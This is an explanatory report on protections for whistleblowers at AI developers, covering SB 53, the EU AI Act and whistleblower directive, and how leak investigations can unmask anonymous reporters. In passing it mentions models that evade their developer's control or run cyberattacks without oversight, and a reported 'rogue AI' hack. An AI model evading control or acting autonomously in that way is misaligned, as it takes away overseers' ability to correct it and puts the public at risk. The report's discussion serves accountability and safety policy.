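The developer would still choose and pay the reviewers, who would check only whether it had followed its own rules. If the six-week test appeared in a project plan but not in the company's safety framework, the reviewers might have no reason to ask about it.

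### The case for publishing policies and figures

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 organisations and individuals have signed. It asks companies for two levels of openness. The first is to publish their whistleblowing policies, so that employees can compare protections before they need them and outsiders can point out weaknesses. The second is to publish figures on how people use the reporting system and what happens to their reports.

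The argument for publishing the policy is strong because a company gives up little by doing so. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Even if that objection is valid, it doesn't apply to a document explaining who reads complaints, which contains no trade secrets.

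Publishing a policy may also improve it, though the evidence is thin. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy and judged that the 2026 version addressed eight of them at least partly. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before AIWI's comments arrived. The new policy still omitted some things that California's SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report.

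The second level is harder to get right. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and once informally shared some usage information with the evaluator METR, but none of the major AI developers publishes such figures regularly. A small developer would also have to avoid publishing details that could help identify a reporter. If it announced that it had received one anonymous report about biological testing, and only nine people had run the test, its managers could start questioning them.

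The number of reports is easy to misread, as the largest study of internal whistleblowing shows. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two US business school professors, obtained 15 years of anonymised records from NAVEX, which provides Anthropic's hotline. The records covered more than 1.2 million internal reports at 936 US public companies. The professors compared companies' use of their reporting systems with how they fared.

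According to Milner-Smyth, who summarised the 2018 study for another hotline company, firms with strong reporting systems had a higher return on assets. They also faced fewer material lawsuits and settled them for less, and fewer of their insiders complained to regulators. Stubben and Welch concluded that heavy hotline use is more often a sign of open communication than of serious trouble.

More reports do not necessarily mean more wrongdoing, because the number of reports also depends on the share of problems that staff report. Suppose staff at one company report 10 of its 100 problems, while staff at another report 30 of 60. The second company receives more reports, but its managers have not heard about 30 problems, compared with 90 at the first.

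The study found an association, which does not prove that reporting made the companies healthier. Good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The data came from a hotline provider, so they offer little basis for comparison with companies that had no hotline.

The result may not carry over to AI developers, mainly because their incentives differ. A company saves money by stopping embezzlement, but it loses money by delaying a release because a model was tested too briefly, and much of the benefit of the delay goes to people outside the company. Managers who gladly act on reports of embezzlement may therefore resist reports of inadequate testing.

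Profits and lawsuits, the study's measures of success, would also give investors little information about the small chance of catastrophe that worries AI researchers. A developer could ignore every warning about its models and still do well on both measures until something went badly wrong, especially if it had broken no law that anyone could sue over.

A further problem is that an AI developer might receive only a handful of serious safety reports in a year, too few for a change in the rate to mean much. The companies in the study each averaged at least 85 reports a year. At an AI developer, one report could also matter more than all the rest. A fall from four reports to two could mean that the company had become safer or that its staff had stopped trusting the hotline, or it could be chance.

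A staff survey could help tell these apart. One of the Future of Life Institute's marks of good practice is an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Unlike a count of reports, such a survey can include employees who saw a problem and told nobody.

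## Which disclosures does the law protect?

In California and the European Union, an employee who tells the authorities that her company has broken the law has fairly strong protection against retaliation. She has much less if the danger she reports is legal, and in California almost none if she takes it to a journalist. Both places also protect her identity to some extent, but the company may still work out who she is. If she reports anonymously, the rules against retaliation matter mainly once the company has identified her.

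### California's general rule

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. When she reports, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of federal, state or local law, but she remains protected if she turns out to be wrong.

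The section also forbids employers from punishing someone because they believe she has made such a report or may make one. This is useful when the report is anonymous. If nine people knew about a violation and the company fires one of them because it guesses she reported it, the company breaks the rule whether or not the guess is correct.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies two limits of California's Section 1102.5 that matter for AI. The section protects employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, and it protects only reports of lawbreaking. Until recently, almost no law governed how California developers tested their models, so an employee who thought the testing was reckless usually had no violation to report. New York's equivalent protects contractors, and it covers reports of substantial dangers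 to public health or safety, even if the danger is to only one person.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and expanded the range of disclosures the law protects. It created new legal duties, so there are more violations to report. It also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken a law.

The duties fall mainly on large developers. Under the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Any employee who reports a breach of these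 duties to the authorities can rely on section 1102.5. LawAI points out that the law now protects employees who correct a company's claims about its own safety framework, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

This closes much of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described, in which a company could ignore its own published safety policy without breaking any law. In the shortened-test case, a large developer violated SB 53 if its framework promised six weeks of biological testing and it did five days. Version B is therefore lawful in California only if the six weeks came from a less formal source, such as a project plan.

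The right to report a lawful danger belongs only to a covered employee, meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must have reasonable cause to believe that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

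- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to qualify, and neither does a risk of hundreds of deaths that would happen separately, at different times. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

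The Act sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. An employee who thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people cannot tell from the text whether that risk qualifies. A court might well decide that it does, given the number of possible deaths, but she would find out only after she had reported the risk and lost her job.

### Whom a covered employee can tell

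SB 53 lists four kinds of recipient for protected disclosures: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "the attorney general" means California's or the federal government's. This makes little difference, because the US attorney general would count as a federal authority anyway. Luskin and LawAI both raise a more serious doubt about whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority".

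The list of protected recipients omits state legislators and California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation to the office, because it is a government agency, but she could lose her protection if the danger she reports there is lawful. The omission of legislators is hard to justify, because a legislator is a sensible person to tell about a gap in the law.

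Large developers must also provide a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must work as follows:

- The employee reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 that she believes in good faith to exist.
- Every month, the company tells her how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

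Under the quarterly rule, a compliance team can no longer keep a covered employee's report from the board. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require an independent investigator. LawAI worries that a company could assign the investigation to its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company and not to the employee.

External reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a company cannot obtain one by filing a records request. The attorney general's annual summary of these reports, due from January 2027, must also protect employees' confidentiality. The law that created the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but does not guarantee this afterwards. LawAI's criticism that the external channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality is therefore slightly too harsh on the hotline.

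### Proving retaliation

SB 53 makes a dismissal easier to challenge when the motive is unclear. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. LawAI says the same rule applies to any employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53.

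Suppose a court finds that a researcher's report contributed to her dismissal, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway over a colleague's complaint. The company should lose, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence. This standard would help in disputes like the one over Ryan Beiermeister's departure from OpenAI.

A covered employee can also ask a court for an order before the case is over. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from reporting, and the order stays in effect during an appeal. An employee who would have to leave the country if she lost her job might benefit more from a quick order than from damages several years later.

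### Where SB 53 falls short

It is not yet clear how many people are covered employees. LawAI describes a broad reading that would include anyone working on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only staff who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law therefore has to guess how a court would read her job description to judge whether she can report it safely.

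The California Legislature could have avoided limiting protection to a narrow category of employees. Its analysis of an earlier draft refers to "an employee", with no special category. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The requirement of reasonable cause already screens out uninformed reports, whatever the reporter's job. This weakens one argument for the narrower category, that safety staff are better placed to judge a catastrophic risk and so their reports should be better informed.

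The law does not cover contractors, although both LawAI and Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think some could argue in court that they are really employees. Outside evaluators are worse off. Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protections for them at the last minute. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability and the developer ignores it, a non-disclosure agreement can stop the evaluator from telling a regulator, the public or even the developer's own board. Silencing evaluators wastes some of the best evidence available, because they have less reason than a developer's managers to play down bad results.

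SB 53 does not protect reports to the press, even in an emergency, and neither does section 1102.5. Luskin mentions another possible remedy, a common-law claim for wrongful discharge, which employees can bring in California when a firing violates public policy. It might help an employee fired for talking to a reporter, but her case would rest on a judge's view of public policy rather than a statute written for her situation.

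A covered employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Suppose she hears from a colleague that a biological test went badly, honestly believes it, and reports it anonymously on thin evidence. If managers identify and punish her, LawAI explains, she has no claim under SB 53 even though she used the channel properly. Early, uncertain warnings are the ones a company can most usefully check in private, so the Act should protect everyone who is entitled to use the channel.

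Managers may well identify an employee who reports anonymously. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made a report. If the company opens its anonymous channel only to covered employees, fewer people could have sent any given report. For example, when nine people knew of a test but only four of them are covered employees, the company knows that a report about the test came from one of those four.

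State fines for retaliation are small relative to a large developer's revenue. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's rules on frameworks, false statements and incident reports. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer, takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes. A lawsuit could cost it far more, and LawAI expects that an employee who won would receive damages. Luskin is less confident, because SB 53 mentions legal fees and court orders but does not explicitly mention back pay or compensation. She also notes that companies can still use arbitration agreements to keep these disputes out of court.

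### Which developers does SB 53 cover?

SB 53 applies only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a company is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

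In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. xAI probably qualified as large too, because the Act counts affiliates' revenue and xAI had merged with X the year before.

Anthropic's position is harder to determine. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to count operations roughly as the Act does.

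Anthropic said only that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a single model above that threshold would be enough to make it a frontier developer. A commenter on the same post, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a lower threshold would bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some are already covered. Anthropic's staff therefore probably have rights under SB 53, but the company's statement does not prove it.

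Even at a company that qualifies, an employee's protection can depend on which model she reports. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, because this part of the Act refers to "foundation models" of any size. The rules on frameworks and false statements apply only to frontier models. If a company published the same false safety report about two models, one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and the other with 5 × 10^25, the first report would violate SB 53 but the second probably would not. To be protected, an engineer who reported the second would have to find another law the company had broken, such as a rule against false advertising.

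The amount of computing is also a poor guide to danger. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face hack outside the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53's definitions of harm could also have excluded it, since most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. In either case, an employee who told the attorney general about the hack could not have claimed protection by arguing that the failure to report it violated SB 53.

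Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that on whether to update the definitions.

Stricter safety rules would also protect more employees, even if the whistleblower provisions stayed the same. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for developers and require independent testing throughout a model's development. If one of those standards set a minimum for biological testing, a company that cut its test below the minimum would be breaking the law. Every employee who knew could report it under section 1102.5 without having to show that anyone was in danger.

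Only people whose employment contracts fall under California law can use these protections. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but employees on the same project may still have different rights if their developer has offices in several states.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could give all employees of AI developers the same rights. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever the number of deaths or dollar amount of damage at stake in the danger they report.

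The bill would protect good-faith reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. People could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

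A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. She could get her job back, with double back pay, compensation and legal fees. A company could not make her sign these rights away in an employment contract or force her into arbitration. By contrast, Luskin notes that arbitration agreements remain valid under SB 53.

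The AI companies' trade-secret objection is weak against this bill, because the only outside recipients it covers are public officials, who can receive secrets without publishing them. A better criticism is that "substantial and specific danger" is still a hard standard to meet for a worker who knows that a test was inadequate but not what an adequate test would have found. The bill also doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so a worker whose reports officials ignored would have no protected next step.

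In 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to legislate, it had not passed the bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anonymous tips to the SEC

Some AI employees can already report anonymously to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the federal laws against misleading investors. An anonymous tipster who wants a reward has to go through a lawyer, who checks her identity and keeps it from the SEC until the agency is ready to pay her. Rewards are 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million.

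Reporting to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer works well for a discloser because the SEC can send her questions through the lawyer, who also keeps a record of what she reported and when. If the company later retaliates, she can use that record to prove that the report was hers, but she still has to show that the company knew or suspected that she made it. The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower programme, offers double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Act protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation.

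The SEC can act only on violations of securities law. In version A of the shortened-test case, the company may have used its false safety report to raise money, which could be fraud. In version B, the company only kept quiet, which is not usually securities fraud.

An SEC rule also forbids companies, including private ones, to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the Commission. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had broken this rule.

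The Defend Trade Secrets Act, another federal law, gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. In version A, the researcher could show a lawyer the testing logs without risking liability under trade secret law. In version B, she may have no violation to report, so she would be wiser to describe the logs than to hand them over.

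### The EU directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects a much wider group than California does. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and suppliers' workers, including former workers and job applicants. It also protects people who help a discloser, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer at work as a result. LawAI thinks the lack of protection for relatives is a weakness in SB 53, because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

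The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. "Breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. The discloser needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns such a breach, but her motive is irrelevant. EU countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information, so a researcher who knowingly said a five-day test took two days could lose her protection and face a penalty.

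Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and a further three months to tell the discloser what they are doing about it. The directive encourages people to report internally when that would work and they do not fear retaliation, but anyone may go straight to a public authority. An authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Neither the organisation nor the authority may reveal the discloser's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle reports unless she consents, with exceptions for some investigations and court cases.

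Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects disclosure to the public. A discloser can go public if she has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and it has not taken appropriate action in time. She can also do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage; or
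- reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably not work, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

These conditions resemble the exceptions that Boot allows for leakers. They seem reasonable, although three to six months is a long time to wait when a company has already released the model. Some countries have separate rules protecting journalists' sources, and the directive leaves those in place.

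The EU lets each member state decide whether organisations must deal with anonymous reports. Under Germany's law, for example, companies should process anonymous reports but do not have to set up a channel for receiving them. The same researcher could therefore have an anonymous channel at an office in one country but not in another.

Under the directive, an anonymous discloser who is later identified and suffers retaliation has the same protection as someone who gave her name, provided she met the conditions when she reported. The burden of proof is also more favourable to her than in California. Once she shows that she made a report and that the company then harmed her, the court presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had another reason. No contract or arbitration clause can waive these rights.

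The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the directive does not protect Google DeepMind's staff in London. British law gives workers more protection than California's when they report a danger that breaks no law, because it covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is at risk and that disclosure is in the public interest. It sets stricter conditions for disclosures to the press than for disclosures to a regulator.

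### Article 87 and the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The AI Office's reporting tool opened in November 2025, so its first users could report securely, but they could rely on the directive's protection against retaliation only if the conduct also broke EU law in another area, such as product safety.

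The tool avoids the differences between countries because the AI Office accepts anonymous reports wherever the discloser works. The AI Office is also the right authority for reports about the largest models, because it supervises their developers directly.

The EU also covers more models than California. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and must assess and reduce the risks. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

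The duty to evaluate matters most for version B. California has no rule on how thoroughly a company must test, but in the EU an employee can argue that a five-day biological test was not a proper evaluation. If her grounds are reasonable, she keeps her protection even if the AI Office later decides that five days was enough.

An American employee should be careful about using the EU's tool. Ganz and Koch suggest that US insiders may take their concerns to Europe if there is no expert office at home. In an AIWI survey of staff at leading developers, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. That is discouraging, even though people who distrust official channels may have been more likely to answer. The AI Office can keep an American's name secret, or never learn it, but it cannot stop a company in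 San Francisco from firing her. SB 53 covers disclosures to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the AI Office is neither. It is also uncertain whether a foreign office counts as a "government agency" under section 1102.5, so she would be relying almost entirely on her anonymity.

### The shortened-test case in California and the EU

The table shows how these rules would apply to three people who know that the biological test took five days: the safety researcher, who is a covered employee; an engineer who maintains the company's computers and has no responsibility for safety; and a contractor who helped run the test. In the California columns, the developer is large and its model was trained using more than 10^26 operations. In the EU columns, all three people work in an EU country. In version B, the six-week figure came only from a project plan.

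| Who reports | California: attorney general | California: journalist | EU: AI Office | EU: journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | | | | |
| Safety researcher | Yes | No | Yes | Only if officials fail to act or an exception applies |
| Engineer | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No | Yes | Same as the researcher |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | No | Yes | Same as the researcher |
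| **Version B** | | | | |
| Safety researcher | Only with reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger | No | Yes, if she reasonably believes the test breached the AI Act | Only with that belief, and if officials fail to act or an exception applies |
| Engineer | Probably not | No | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
| Contractor | No | No | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |

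Version A is simple for the two employees in California, who know that the published report is false. A false statement about the management of catastrophic risk violates SB 53, so they do not have to show that the model is dangerous. The contractor knows just as much and may have seen more of the test than the engineer did, but the company could end his contract the day after he called the attorney general. Anonymity therefore matters more for him than for either employee.

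In version B, Californian law gives the researcher an incentive to make her report more alarming, even if that makes it less accurate. The most honest report she can make is that a six-week test took five days and that she does not know what the missing weeks would have found. But SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger", and such a cautious report may not meet that standard. She can include any facts that make the danger credible without exaggerating, and worrying early results from this test would make her case much stronger.

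Under EU law, she has to explain why five days of evaluation was inadequate, which is a more sensible test because she knows about that from her own work. The engineer has the same right in principle. He may find it harder to show reasonable grounds, though, because he knows how long the computers ran but not whether the results justified stopping early.

The engineer in California could try to bring version B under the law's protection by telling the researcher what he knows. If she then has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger, she can report it with protection that he lacks. But one more person would then know what he thinks of the test, and the company might later ask her who told her.

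An employee who contacts both a regulator and a journalist can weaken her own case. Suppose the researcher in version A reports to California's attorney general on Monday and to a newspaper on Wednesday, and the company fires her on Friday. The law protects Monday's report, but the company will argue that it fired her for breaching confidentiality on Wednesday. It would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her even without Monday's report, and a record of firing other people who leaked to the press might be enough. In the EU, she could argue that the law also protected her disclosure to the newspaper, but only if she had first given the authority time to act or could show that an exception applied.

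## Can anonymity survive a leak investigation, and what kind of channel helps?

An employee can stay anonymous through a leak investigation if many people knew the facts she disclosed, but usually not if only a few did. This is true even if the reporting form doesn't ask for her name. The choice of channel still matters a great deal, mainly because it determines whether the company ever reads what she wrote.

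### OpenAI's reported search tool

In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI was using a custom version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives the chatbot the text of news stories about the company's internal affairs. The chatbot, which can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages, finds files and message channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

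The report came from one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Neither The Decoder nor AIWI, which lists the story among its cases, records a reply from the company. The account is still plausible, because OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that analyses data and can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs. The Decoder suggests that the search tool could be built on this agent. Former employees cited in Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* said that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly discusses their work on Slack, which would give such a tool plenty to search.

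Companies looked for leakers long before they had chatbots. The main change is probably that searching now takes less work. Checking thousands of people's messages by hand makes sense only after a serious leak, but a chatbot could do it after every article.

This risk is greatest for a source who talks to reporters more than once. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each of a source's stories contains facts that 40 of them knew. After the first story, she is one of 40 suspects. If the groups overlap only by chance, one or two of the other 39 will also have known the facts in the second story. After the third, she will almost certainly be the only person who knew the facts in all three.

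A search like this can also expose people who never spoke to a reporter. An employee who opened a test log in order to write to a regulator would appear on the same access list as the newspaper's source. AIWI says that legal scholars raised questions about the tool under California labour law, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency.

Investigators don't always need special tools to find the source of a leak. OpenAI investigated internally before it fired three researchers in October over an alleged leak to an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Few employees deal with such organisations, so anyone investigating a leak to one would start with a short list of suspects.

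### Counting the suspects

In the shortened-test case, an investigator could identify the nine people who knew by combining ordinary records. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, of whom 40 could open the test log, 12 attended the meeting where managers cut the schedule, and nine belong to both groups. If the researcher's report quotes the log and describes the meeting, she is probably one of the nine. If it describes the log as it stood on a certain date, and access records show that only three of the nine opened it that day, the investigator can narrow the list to those three.

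Computer scientists can measure this loss of anonymity in bits. Each bit of information halves the number of suspects, so picking out one person from 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

| What the report reveals | Suspects left | Bits given away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 1,000 | 0 |
| The log | 40 | 4.6 |
| The log and the meeting | 9 | 6.8 |
| The log, the meeting and the date | 3 | 8.4 |

She has revealed 8.4 of the 10 bits needed to identify her through three facts, without mentioning her name, job or team, and using an anonymous form would not change that.

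One of three suspects may be more likely than the others to be the source. If the researcher objected at the meeting and the other two said nothing, her manager might think there is an 80% chance that she was the source. That would be poor evidence in court, but it may be enough for a manager deciding whose contract to renew.

She can protect herself by leaving out the meeting and the date, which makes her one of 40 possible sources again. The log still proves that the test took five days, but she gives up the evidence of who decided to shorten it. A regulator could find that out later by asking the company for the minutes.

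Counting who had access can also mislead the company. An engineer who heard about the test over lunch appears in no access record, so the source may not be among the three. Even if the source is one of them, the other two are innocent, so a company that treats access as proof of leaking will punish people who leaked nothing.

### Why good software is not enough

In *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, the computer scientists Bettina Berendt and Stefan Schiffner call this problem "epistemic non-anonymisability": the content of a message can identify its author even if nobody can trace the message. It is one of five ways they describe in which an anonymous reporter can lose her anonymity:

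- She gives herself away directly, for example with a telling username.
- An address, such as her computer's internet address, leads back to her.
- The company's monitoring shows who opened, downloaded or printed a document.
- The time of the report, her voice on a phone line or her writing style narrows the field.
- Only a few people could have known what the report says.

Well-designed software can solve the first two. The Tor network, for example, encrypts a message and passes it through three computers, each of which has only the addresses of the previous stop and the next one. The sender stays hidden unless the people running all three work together to identify her. But Tor can't remove her name from the log of who printed a file. Reality Winner leaked a National Security Agency document to a news site, and Berendt and Schiffner say she was identified through a combination of logging,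 watermarks and carelessness by the media.

Some commercial hotlines may not even solve the first two problems. Most providers claim to handle anonymous reports without explaining how, and some may do little more than avoid recording IP addresses. Berendt and Schiffner prefer GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop, two free systems built on Tor.

The other three problems depend largely on how managers run the company. Small meetings, restricted files and watermarked printouts all shrink the anonymity set. An AI developer has good reasons for some of these measures, since the log of a test on biological weapons may contain answers that would be dangerous if stolen. So the company can't simply give everyone access to protect disclosers.

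An AI developer can limit who searches its access records and for what purpose. Berendt and Schiffner say that companies should keep access to such records to a minimum. A developer could let its security team search them freely for an intruder, but require an independent director's approval before anyone searched for the author of a complaint. If the complaint says that a manager cut a test short, that manager should certainly not be able to look up who read the test's log.

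Besides technology, Berendt and Schiffner rely on legal protection and on a workplace that learns from its mistakes. They model this workplace on incident reporting in hospitals and aviation, where anonymity also helps. They accept that some wrongs are not errors, and their model works better for version B, where managers may have misjudged how long a test needed, than for version A, where someone published a falsehood.

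The law protects anonymous reporters less well if officials think there is nobody to protect. Italy's anti-corruption agency wrote that public bodies generally process anonymous reports on the understanding that "there is no whistleblower to protect". Berendt and Schiffner object that an anonymous reporter is still a person whom someone may later identify, and that most reporting systems give her a code she could use to prove she made the report.

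### How the Norwegian lottery's whistleblower stayed hidden

Peer Jacob Svenkerud went to the board chairman in person, so his disclosure was confidential rather than anonymous. His identity stayed secret for 29 months, and good software had nothing to do with it.

The National Communication Association summarises three explanations from the scholars who studied the case, one of whom was Svenkerud himself. His 17 confidants rarely or never spoke to one another, and said almost nothing about him when they did. Svenkerud and the chairman had a tense history, including a dispute over a business deal years earlier, so few people would have guessed that they were working together. They were also careful about where and when they talked, meeting in secret or disguising the purpose of a meeting.

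Luck probably helped as well. If all 17 had known from the start and each had a 1% chance of letting the secret slip in any given month, the chance of 29 months without a slip would have been less than 1%. At a monthly risk of 0.1% per person, it would have been about 61%. A discloser who needs 17 confidants will probably lose her anonymity sooner than Svenkerud, who lost his when a newspaper named him.

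His method would still work against a tool that searches messages, as long as there were none to find. An AI researcher could do the same by meeting a director in person and writing nothing on the company's systems. But she would need a director she trusted, and Svenkerud's chairman was unusually suitable because he had already tried to control the chief executive's spending.

### Five kinds of channel compared

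| Channel | Who learns her identity | Can the recipient ask questions? | Who can act on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Possibly nobody, though someone may recognise her voice | Only if she calls back | The company |
| Outside ombudsman | The ombudsman | Yes | The company, on the ombudsman's advice |
| Two-way anonymous messaging | Nobody, if the software works and the content does not identify her | Yes, while she keeps checking for messages | Whoever runs the system, either the company or a regulator |
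| Lawyer as go-between | The lawyer | Yes, through the lawyer | Whoever receives the lawyer's letter |
| Regulator's office with rewards | Her lawyer at first, and the office when it pays her | Yes | The office, if someone broke a law it enforces |

An outside ombudsman is an independent person, often a lawyer, whom a company appoints to hear complaints. The ombudsman knows who the discloser is, so he can check that she works on biological testing, and he can remove the date and the meeting from her report before the company sees it. An anonymous form can't do either. But the company usually pays him and can ignore his advice.

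In another experiment in his dissertation, Young found that people thought online reporting protected anonymity significantly better than phone hotlines or a manager's open-door policy. But the experiment measured only perceptions. An online report that cites a specific log, meeting and date identifies its author just as well as a phone call with the same details would.

 

The researcher is probably safer giving her name to an outsider who can demand records, such as a regulator, than sending the company an anonymous message. Her managers would learn from the message that one of three people had complained, but they would learn nothing of a report to a regulator until the regulator acted.

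Contacting an outsider has its own risks for an employee whom the company watches closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how countries could check that others are keeping to an AI treaty, suggests that Tor may be viable for employees who are not under close watch. An employee who is being watched closely should at least avoid using the company's laptop and network.

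A safe channel is of little use if nobody has to respond. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-led project to build highly capable AI, recommends a channel for dissent that resolves safety concerns rather than just collecting them. None of the five channels in the table does this on its own. To add it, a company could require someone independent of the testing team to decide before release whether the test had been long enough.

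### Holding reports until enough of them match

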